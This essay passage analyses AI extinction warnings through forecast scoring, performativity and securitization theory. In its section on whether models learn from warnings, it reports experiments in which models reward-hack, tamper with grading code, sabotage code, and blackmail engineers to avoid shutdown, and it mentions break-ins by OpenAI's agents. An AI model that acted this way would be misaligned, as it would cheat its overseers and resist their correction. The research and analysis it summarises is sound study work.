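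The word was soon applied to extinction warnings too. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* used it this way, and Horning notes that critics use it for fears of a rogue AGI. Vinsel made a similar argument in 2023, without using the word, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He described both the pause letter and Sam Altman's claim that AI will eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined as feverish visions that don't help a business decide what to buy.

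His evidence there was the poor record of earlier forecasts. He cited a 2016 study by Oxford University and Deloitte, which found it highly probable that machines would eliminate many jobs by 2030, and wrote that the trends of the following seven years didn't support this. That is a fair reason for caution about forecasts of job losses, although the forecast period still had seven years left. He also quoted Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The second half of that law doesn't support dismissing a long-run danger.

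To decide whether an extinction warning is criti-hype, an analyst can trace where its claims came from. If a campaigner's only evidence that a model is dangerous is the developer's announcement, the label may fit. It doesn't fit I. J. Good's 1965 warning, because there were no AI companies then whose claims he could repeat. It also doesn't fit an evaluator who tests a model and reports what it did. Even when a warning relies entirely on a developer's claims, the analyst has to show that the developer exaggerated, because repeating a true announcement isn't hype.

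Vinsel has since applied the complaint to his own field. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he criticises scholars who denounce technology's harms but choose to study the newest hyped inventions, which few people use yet.

### Scoring forecasts on both sides

The best way to find out whether someone exaggerated is to compare a dated forecast with what happened. For extinction warnings, this means scoring the smaller predictions made by people on both sides. Many of these are too vague to score. Bareis quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the next year. Hendrix opens with a clip of Elon Musk saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. Neither von der Leyen nor Musk named a test for whether the prediction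 had come true.

*AI 2027* is more specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and four co-authors published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings they kill everyone. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025. On quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, while most of their other predictions were on schedule.

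Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. MATH has competition maths problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

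| Forecast | Forecaster | What they expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress in 2025, with the scenario's own pace as 100 | Authors of *AI 2027* | 100 | About 65 | About 1.5 times too fast |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 | Brier score 0.95 |
| The same | AI experts | 8.6% chance | The same | Brier score 0.84 |
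| AI does at least as well on MATH by mid-2025 as it in fact did | Superforecasters; AI experts | 9.3%; 21.4% | AI reached that level | Too slow |
| The same for MMLU | Superforecasters; AI experts | 7.2%; 25% | AI reached that level | Too slow |
| The same for QuALITY | Superforecasters; AI experts | 20.1%; 43.5% | AI reached that level | Too slow, but the experts only slightly |

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and it happens, the score is

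(1 − p)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.977², or 0.95, which is much worse than if they had said 50 percent.

The benchmark rows have to be read differently because the institute used the actual result as the threshold. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster would give results at least that good an average probability of 50 percent. The superforecasters averaged 12 percent on the three benchmarks and the experts 30 percent. Three related questions are too few to prove much, and the experts' average could be bad luck, but the superforecasters' average, together with their Olympiad forecast, looks more like a real tendency to underestimate AI progress.

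A critic who said in April 2025 that *AI 2027* exaggerated the pace of progress was therefore right about that year. At 65 percent of the forecast pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after about three years and one month. That error is real, but small for somebody deciding whether to prepare. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, whereas in the scenario AI speeds up its own development. The forecasters graded their own work, and gave it a mediocre grade despite having some reason to be generous.

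In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for the AI experts. The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks weaken one reason for a low estimate, the belief that dangerous abilities are a long way off. The errors don't show that 0.38 percent is too low, because skill at mathematics doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous.

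### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked whether the academic literature gives good reasons to take the danger seriously. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for works that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that use phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, and removing 45 duplicates left 188. After reading the abstracts they kept 110, and after reading the papers they dropped another 29. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81, using a shared coding sheet to record how each paper defines AI and risk, how it handles time and probability, and what social and material conditions it considers.

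On definitions, they found that many papers measure AI against humans, through the Turing test, games or benchmarks. A considerable proportion tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and assume machines will acquire these but do not explain how. Authors often move from AI to AGI without defining AGI. A few reject the search for a definition and ask instead which human rights a system could threaten, however intelligent it is.

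The criticism about consciousness is strong against the papers that assume consciousness. It doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which requires that systems can plan and understand what power would do for them, but not that they feel anything.

Bareis and colleagues found numerical probability estimates throughout the literature. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two others argue that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. The reviewers think that such numbers make speculation look precise, make authors look like "experts" and make readers feel pressure to act.

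A number can do all of this even when it has little support, so a reader should ask how its author arrived at it. But numbers don't always support alarm, since the 0.05 percent estimate comes from a paper that argues the danger is small. Numbers also make it possible to show that a forecaster was wrong. The institute could score the superforecasters' 2.3 percent, but nobody will ever score the reviewers' conclusion that the danger belongs among "wishful worries", a phrase they took from the historian David Brock, who used it for problems it would be nice to have.

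Their third finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, energy, investment and politics. They mention three exceptions. B. Singler examined how stories of an AI apocalypse affect people's dreams of the future and their ideas about themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad argued, in a paper separate from his work on power-seeking, that limits on hardware and research productivity make an intelligence explosion unlikely. D. Leggett compared an uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism. The reviewers suspect that authors leave these conditions out because discussing them would complicate the story.

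The reviewers' search method may explain part of this. They included only peer-reviewed work in the two databases, because they took indexing as a sign of quality. That excludes most books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and preprints, where much of the technical research on AI safety first appears. It also excludes Carlsmith's report, which had not been published in a journal. The search terms would miss an experiment on reward hacking that never mentions extinction. *AI 2027*, which came out after the search and without peer review, discusses chips, data centres and the rivalry between America and China at length. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view in the field, but they mention this mainly to explain why critical voices are missing.

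They also describe their findings with words like "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether an assumption appears in 20 papers or 60. They have published the list of papers, so somebody else could count. At least one of their summaries is wrong. They cite a book that records a debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and attribute to both men the view that advanced AI depends mainly on an unforeseen new idea, although Hanson was arguing against it.

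The review is good evidence that much of the peer-reviewed writing on extinction from AI defines its terms carelessly and does not discuss economics. The reviewers go further and conclude that extinction scenarios are not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritise. To support that conclusion, they would have had to examine the best version of the argument, wherever it was published.

### The wrong politicians

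Bareis and colleagues open their review with examples of the extinction narrative shaping policy. Some are accurate, such as von der Leyen repeating the extinction statement's wording to the European Parliament in September 2023, but others contain mistakes. The review dates Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to August 2024, as does Bareis's chatbot study, but Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The review also calls the bill's framing alarmist and quotes a phrase about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but its source is a legislative committee's analysis of the bill, not the bill itself.

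The reviewers make a more serious mistake about the Trump administration. They write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists existential risk among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, and his firm campaigned against SB 1047. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years but later turned against its message. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By then, Trump had revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Musk, the reviewers' other example, has warned of extinction for years and did ally himself with Trump, but the administration's first decisions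 on AI went against such warnings.

The reviewers seem to have treated rich, politically connected technologists as one group with one agenda. Their checklist for spotting questionable warnings includes whether an author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Andreessen has a financial interest in AI, but it gives him a reason to dismiss the danger. An analyst has to check what a person's position is before explaining it by their interests.

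## Testing whether a warning changes what it predicts

Scoring a forecast against the outcome works only if the forecast didn't affect the outcome. The capacity of a statement or model to change the thing it describes is called performativity. Astronomers can announce the return of Halley's comet without changing its orbit, but if depositors hear a rumour that their bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, they can ruin a sound bank. The sociologist Robert K. Merton used both examples in a 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy. An extinction warning might bring the danger closer, as the rumour did, or it might prompt precautions that prevent it.

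### Promises, prophecies and strawberries

The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in the 1950s that some sentences do things instead of describing them. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* contrasts "the cat sits on the mat", which describes the cat, with "I promise to feed the cat", which places the speaker under an obligation. Austin called sentences like the second one performative.

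STS scholars use the word more loosely. The same blog post recounts a Twitter exchange in which one of them, Jack Stilgoe, wrote of the scientist David Keith's "promise" that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would be cheap and technically easy. Keith wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to have made, and his book went on to discuss the dangers. In the looser sense, he didn't need to have promised anything, because describing a future that might lead other people to act was enough.

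Extinction warnings can change the danger only in this looser way, because saying that AI might disempower humanity does not itself disempower anyone. An analyst therefore has to find the people or machines that a warning influenced.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He also described the opposite, a "suicidal" prophecy, which leads people to prevent what it predicts. The first definition doesn't quite fit extinction warnings, because nobody knows whether they were false to begin with.

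In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon argued that economists shape markets as well as study them. One of his examples was a strawberry auction in the Sologne region of France. An adviser trained in economics had designed it to match the textbook description of a perfect market, and growers and buyers then behaved much as they do in the textbook.

### The formula that traders carried onto the floor

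Donald MacKenzie thought that Callon's claim covered several different things. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he distinguished four grades of performativity:

1. Generic: people in a market use an economic theory.
2. Effective: using the theory makes a difference to what happens in the market.
3. Barnesian: using it makes the market more like the theory's description. MacKenzie named this after Barry Barnes, who had argued that some social facts, such as the value of money, exist because people believe in them.
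4. Counterperformative: using it makes the market less like the description.

His main case is the pricing of options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a fixed date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value, which Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, helped to develop:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

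C is the value of the option, S the current share price, K the fixed price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. Traders can look up all the inputs except σ, the share's volatility, which they must estimate. The reasoning is that someone who holds an option and keeps adjusting an offsetting position in the share bears no risk, and so should earn only the ordinary interest rate. For a $100 share, a fixed price of $100, six months, 5 percent interest and 30 percent volatility, the formula gives an option value of $9.63.

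The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened that spring. MacKenzie reports that prices commonly deviated from the formula by 30 to 40 percent in its first months, so the option in the example might have sold for about $6 or $13. By 1980 the typical deviation was about 2 percent, or less than 20 cents on this option. Meanwhile, Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the trading floor. They bought options that were cheap by the formula and sold expensive ones, which pushed prices towards those on the sheets.

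This looks like Barnesian performativity, but Black and Scholes may have correctly worked out what competing traders would do anyway. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh found in 2006 that investors in Johannesburg had priced options roughly in line with the formula some 60 years before anyone wrote it down. Trading in Chicago also became cheaper and more competitive during the 1970s. MacKenzie's evidence that traders used the sheets is strong, but it's harder to say how far prices would have moved without them.

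The formula no longer fitted option prices well after the crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Since then, options that protect against a steep fall have cost more than the formula implies if one assumes the same volatility for all options on the same shares. Before the crash, large investors had used option theory to design "portfolio insurance", which required them to sell as prices fell. MacKenzie suspected that their selling made the crash worse. If so, it was a case of counterperformativity, because using the theory contributed to the kind of sudden price movement that the theory assumes doesn't happen.

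### Four questions for a warning

The grades suggest four questions about an extinction warning:

1. What did someone say, and when?
2. Who acted on it, and how do we know that the warning influenced them?
3. By what route did their action change the risk?
4. What would have happened without the warning?

Answers to the first two can establish generic performativity. To go further, an analyst has to estimate a difference:

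P(catastrophe with the warning) − P(catastrophe without it).

A positive difference means the warning made the outcome it predicted more likely, and a negative difference means it made that outcome less likely. New laws, grants and institutes that wouldn't have existed without the warning are effects of it, but they change this difference only if they change the danger.

### Companies founded out of fear

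In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. The email became public during Musk's legal dispute with the company. It is better evidence of motive than a later interview because Altman wrote it in private before the company existed, though he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI.

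DeepMind and Anthropic are also examples. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute organised. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

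It is therefore fairly clear that warnings helped create these companies, but much less clear whether that increased the risk. More companies meant more money and more pressure to release products early, but they also hired many of the people who now study how to make AI safe. Google had its own AI researchers in 2015, and in 2017 some of them published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so powerful models would probably have arrived without OpenAI, perhaps a few years later and from other companies. A delay would have reduced the risk only if people had used it to solve safety problems.

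### Warnings that start a race

*Nature*'s editors complained in 2023 that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations. The atomic bomb shows how this can happen. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new type of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was working on one. The United States eventually built such bombs, while the German programme never came close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American-led project, resigned in 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. The letter's own effect is uncertain, though, because a British report in 1941 did much to convince American officials that a bomb could be built.

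For AI, the analyst has to separate talk of extinction from talk of a race. The pause letter asked all laboratories to stop, whereas many people who want America to beat China think extinction is far-fetched. OpenAI used competition with China as an argument against a safety bill, SB 1047. To support *Nature*'s complaint, a critic would need to find officials or executives who sped up because someone had warned them of disaster. Altman's email is evidence that this happened at one company. Commercial hopes and ordinary military rivalry could explain why governments are racing just as well.

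### Warnings that defeat themselves

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. A simulation by NASA scientists and their colleagues later suggested that, without restrictions, two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The restrictions therefore seem to have prevented much of the damage, so the warning was not a false alarm.

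The millennium bug is harder to judge. Programmers had warned that computers would misread the year 2000, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had made few repairs. The repairs surely prevented some failures, though perhaps not enough to justify their cost.

The fourth question is harder to answer for AI than for either of these cases because nobody has a model of AI risk as good as the atmospheric chemists' model of ozone. People can also easily credit a warning for a change that something else caused. For example, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents explain its 2026 training pauses better than the one-sentence warning that Altman signed in 2023. Most extinction warnings predict disaster if people build powerful systems without adequate precautions, so successful precautions wouldn't prove them wrong.

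### Do language models learn from the warnings?

A warning might also influence AI systems directly. Language models learn from internet text, including stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seizes power. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models trained on such text will behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

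In an early experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated documents claiming that the company's model Claude often cheats to earn a high score. The documents discussed the cheating but gave no examples to copy. Further training on them raised the largest model's rate of cheating on test tasks from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and a smaller model's from 4.1 to 7.2 percent. Training instead on documents claiming that Claude never cheats lowered the rates to 3.5 and 2.9 percent. One model in the series did not get worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

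Hu and colleagues then put the smaller model through more realistic versions of post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant. This removed almost all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the code that grades the model's answers, but milder effects sometimes remained. They called the work preliminary and acknowledged that they had used an unusually large volume of text on one subject.

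Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers gave all four models short scenarios with one good and one bad option, based on writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. There were two sets of scenarios, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

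| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Thousands of documents about AI choosing the bad option in very similar situations raised the rate by only six points, and did not raise it on the other questions. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour and could more easily be trained out of it. But when the researchers added the documents only late in the raw model's training, the harmful effect was larger, and some of it survived post-training.

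In the second row, removing text about AI cut the rate by 14 points. The filter removed science fiction and neutral discussions of AI along with the warnings, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the warnings. Tice and colleagues also note that their tests were simple choices between two options, that they could do only one training run for each condition, and that they left out several post-training methods that leading companies use.

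Later work with OpenAI's own training methods, however, found that in most settings documents about misaligned AI improved the models' behaviour as much as documents about aligned AI did. The researchers think this is because either type mainly makes a model more aware of the issue. Neither type broadly improved results on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down, and one did so in up to 96 percent of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the models were falling back on ideas about AI from their original training text, most likely from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This is good evidence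 that encouraging stories help, but the researchers didn't remove the frightening stories and retrain the model, so it isn't direct evidence that those stories caused the blackmail.

Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own product's behaviour. Anthropic does have an interest in that explanation, but the accusation is only partly fair. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic also admits that its post-training failed to discourage the blackmail, because the training consisted almost entirely of conversations and the blackmail happened when models could act on their own. Better stories would not fully solve the problem either. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

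The blackmail tests were meant as a warning. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers included. The quotation shows the team's aim, not whether any policymaker acted. But the published results could end up in the training text of later models. Because of this possibility, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training predated the results.

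Training text also has limits when it is meant to protect a model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more widely. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. They hoped that if the model later learned to cheat, it would not become worse in other ways, but the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

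### When critics assume the effect

Some critics claim that extinction warnings have large political effects, but their evidence is a close reading of texts. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 texts about AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They took from the historian Reinhart Koselleck the idea of a mobilising concept, a word like "communism" that describes a future and motivates people to bring it about. They argue that "AI" now works this way. Both enthusiasts and those who expect catastrophe describe a single future that is arriving fast. They argue that this leaves no time for slow democratic decisions and hands power to technology companies and experts.

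They answer the first question, about what people said, in useful detail. They even observe that critics focused on present harm also demand urgent action. But they don't identify anyone who gave up on democratic decision-making after reading the texts, or compare AI with an issue that people discussed less urgently. The record since then is mixed. Company heads had a prominent place at the 2023 British summit, but California legislators spent months amending SB 1047 in public, and AI safety later became an issue in congressional elections. In the two American cases, the warnings seem to have given voters and legislators more to debate.

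Salla Westerstrand and two colleagues made a broader argument in 2024, using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Habermas held that people who honestly try to reach agreement claim that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by shared norms. He called speech strategic when the speaker tries to influence others by means other than the better argument. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the case for AI as an extinction risk fails on all three counts.

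On truth, they argue that it is a mistake to explain intelligence by the physical parts of a brain, and therefore a mistake to expect engineers to build it. But Joseph Carlsmith's argument requires only a machine that plans and persuades well enough, whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. On sincerity, they cite OpenAI's lobbying to weaken European rules while Altman called for regulation, but concede that they can't know what speakers privately believe. On rightness, they object that the warnings rest on Western individualism and on longtermism. But many people who care little about the far future would still not want everyone to die.

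Westerstrand and colleagues base their claim about the warnings' effects on the premise that the way people talk about a technology shapes its development. That is often true, but an analyst needs to find out how much it matters in a particular case. Their one good example of a warning in use is from September 2023, when Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the extinction statement to the United Nations and called it an expert consensus. They also cite the British government's AI taskforce, but its funding predates the statement. And if they are right that superintelligent machines are impossible, no warning can help to bring them about, though the warnings could still affect laws and budgets.

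### Believing a warning that makes itself truer

Finding that a warning is performative isn't a reason to disbelieve it. If warnings about AI led people to found companies that are now building something dangerous, then the danger is real and the warnings have increased it. A critic can't consistently blame the warnings for that danger and also call it imaginary.

Merton's bank example shows why it helps to change the circumstances that make a rumour dangerous. A depositor who stayed at home because the rumour was false could still have lost everything once the others had withdrawn their money. After the United States introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s, ordinary savers had much less reason to join a run, whatever they heard about their bank.

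One suggestion for AI is to say less in public. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* cites Anthropic's 2025 experiment to argue that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make AI more likely to cause it. But outsiders can't correct a mistaken warning or prepare for a sound one if they never see it. The experiments suggest a remedy that doesn't require secrecy. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of those examples described a dangerous option that the AI then turned down.

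## Analysing a warning as a bid for exceptional measures

The 2023 extinction statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have claimed unusual powers to deal with both. Many confined people to their homes during the coronavirus pandemic, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress. Securitization theory, from the study of international relations, describes how speakers win acceptance for such powers by presenting something as a threat to survival. An analyst can use it to ask whether people who warn of extinction want governments to go beyond normal politics, and whether any government has done so.

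### From Eastern Europe to a general method

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver developed the idea by studying Europe in the Cold War. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he treats "security" as a speech act in Austin's sense. By calling something a security problem, an official claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe claimed this right over much ordinary contact with the West because they feared it would stir up opposition. Western supporters of détente, the easing of Cold War tensions, tried to make those governments feel safer so they would have fewer excuses for repression. In 1989 the claim stopped working. According to Wæver, the ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves, and nobody wanted to call the country to order.

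Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), turned this into a method for any issue, from migration to the environment. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. The analyst looks for four things:

1. The securitizing actor, who presents something as a threat to survival.
2. The referent object, which is whatever the actor says must survive, such as a state, a nation or a species.
3. The audience, whose acceptance the actor needs.
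4. The exceptional measure, which breaks rules that would otherwise bind the actor. Examples are secrecy, rule by decree and detention without trial.

An actor who presents a threat in this way makes a securitizing move, which becomes a securitization only if the audience accepts it. In early 2020 governments warned that a new virus could kill vast numbers of people, and most people accepted orders they would normally have refused. If they had refused, the virus would have stayed in normal politics, where people weigh a problem against other goals and compromise.

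Buzan and colleagues also argue that acceptance is more likely if the speaker has authority and follows the familiar form of a security claim, with a threat, a point of no return and a way out. They add that it helps if the danger involves things people already fear, such as tanks. The extinction statement draws on such a fear by listing AI alongside nuclear war.

### What counts as success

The 1998 book is not entirely clear about when a move has succeeded. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" helped to securitize a threat, points out that the book describes securitization both as something a speaker does in speaking and as a process that must then convince an audience.

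The difference comes from Austin. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, her words change their rights and duties by convention. If the groom's mother cries, the registrar's words caused that too, but not by convention. Philosophers call the change in rights and duties an illocutionary effect and the tears a perlocutionary effect.

In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) uses this to separate two versions of the theory. In the philosophical version, which he and Wæver favour, the analyst studies which rights, duties and permissions a security claim creates. In the sociological version, which the political scientist Thierry Balzacq did most to develop, the analyst asks why an audience was persuaded, given its fears, its history and the speaker's power. Vuori thinks researchers can study both but need different evidence for each. They can work out what a speaker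 claims from the words and the conventions behind them, but they need evidence beyond the words to learn whether anybody became frightened.

He also distinguishes an audience that gives moral support from one that can grant new powers. The distinction matters for AI because voters who tell pollsters they want a pause can only encourage Congress to order one.

Vuori adds that speakers commit themselves by making a security claim, even if it fails. That may explain why critics were so angry when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement, so critics felt entitled to hold his company to it.

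### The 2023 statement, step by step

In the extinction statement, the referent object is all of humanity. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) use the term "macrosecuritization" for a securitization on a scale larger than a single state. It can group many smaller security claims under one, as when Cold War governments treated local strikes and distant civil wars as parts of a single struggle. But it is hard to find an audience for a claim about humanity as a whole. Nations define themselves partly against other nations, whereas humanity has no human rival and no government to accept a claim on its behalf.

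The speakers were scientists and company heads, unlike in Wæver's cases, where officials claimed powers for themselves. If the signatories wanted exceptional powers at all, governments would hold those powers and use them over companies such as Altman's.

The statement has no addressee. "Global priority" suggests governments, but also fits charities, universities and the companies themselves. The signatories didn't ask for a particular measure either, and one can prioritise something within an ordinary budget. The statement therefore contains a threat and a referent object, but leaves readers to imagine the exceptional measure.

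Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a complete securitizing move two months earlier. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for Time in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. No government adopted the proposal.

The vaguer statement did better. Ursula von der Leyen and Oliver Dowden quoted it in speeches. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They didn't mention extinction, and they agreed to cooperate on research and policy rather than take emergency powers. Politicians accepted much of the description of the danger, but doing so required little of them.

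### What governments have done since

The table lists four actions that governments have taken on the most powerful models, and compares each with normal politics.

| Action | What it involved | Did it leave normal politics? |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models had to report on training and safety tests | Slightly: he relied on a defence law from 1950 instead of asking Congress for a new one |
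| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large developers must publish their safety policies | No: legislators debated and passed it |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and further talks | No: rival states often hold such talks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No: the promises are voluntary |

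The two actions of September 2026 are less dramatic than they look. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press described its contents in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On the same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. A government that had accepted extinction as an emergency would be unlikely to let companies decide whether to keep their promises.

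Four days before the accord, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced the channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange by November. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and it was useful because each side could destroy the other. Governments can use ordinary diplomacy to address a threat to survival, and choosing it doesn't mean they think the danger is small.

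An appointment in October fits securitization better. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". By giving the job to an intelligence chief, Trump treated AI as a security matter in practice, whatever he said about regulation. But the appointment doesn't show which threat he had in mind, and he is as likely to have meant losing to China as extinction.

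None of these actions is good evidence that the statement itself influenced governments, and the 2026 actions came soon after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how American institutions talk about AI. They chose 25 speech acts, including government reports, statements by scientists and articles from CNN and the New York Times. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how people with authority use language to shape what others take for granted. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", counted each code and checked which occurred together. They then interpreted the results by considering who had written each text and why.

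They found two patterns, which they call grammars. In the threat grammar, a speaker names an enemy, insists on urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In the risk grammar, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. Two of the texts fitted neither pattern and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

The contrast is clearest between two official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codes and "regulation" 3.34 percent. The report mentions China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 order, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think much of this difference comes from the institutions' tasks, since a security commission looks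 for adversaries, while the White House was planning rules and so looked for risks. They also consider whether Republican and Democratic administrations differ, but had too few texts to tell.

One of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's counts bears on the complaint that talk of doomsday feeds an arms race. "Adversary" occurred together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" occurred together with "control" 41 times, with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". In these texts, then, people who wrote about catastrophe were asking for control of the technology, while talk of military uses went with talk of enemies. The texts were not chosen at random, and word counts can't detect whether someone who reads a catastrophe warning might still decide to build faster.

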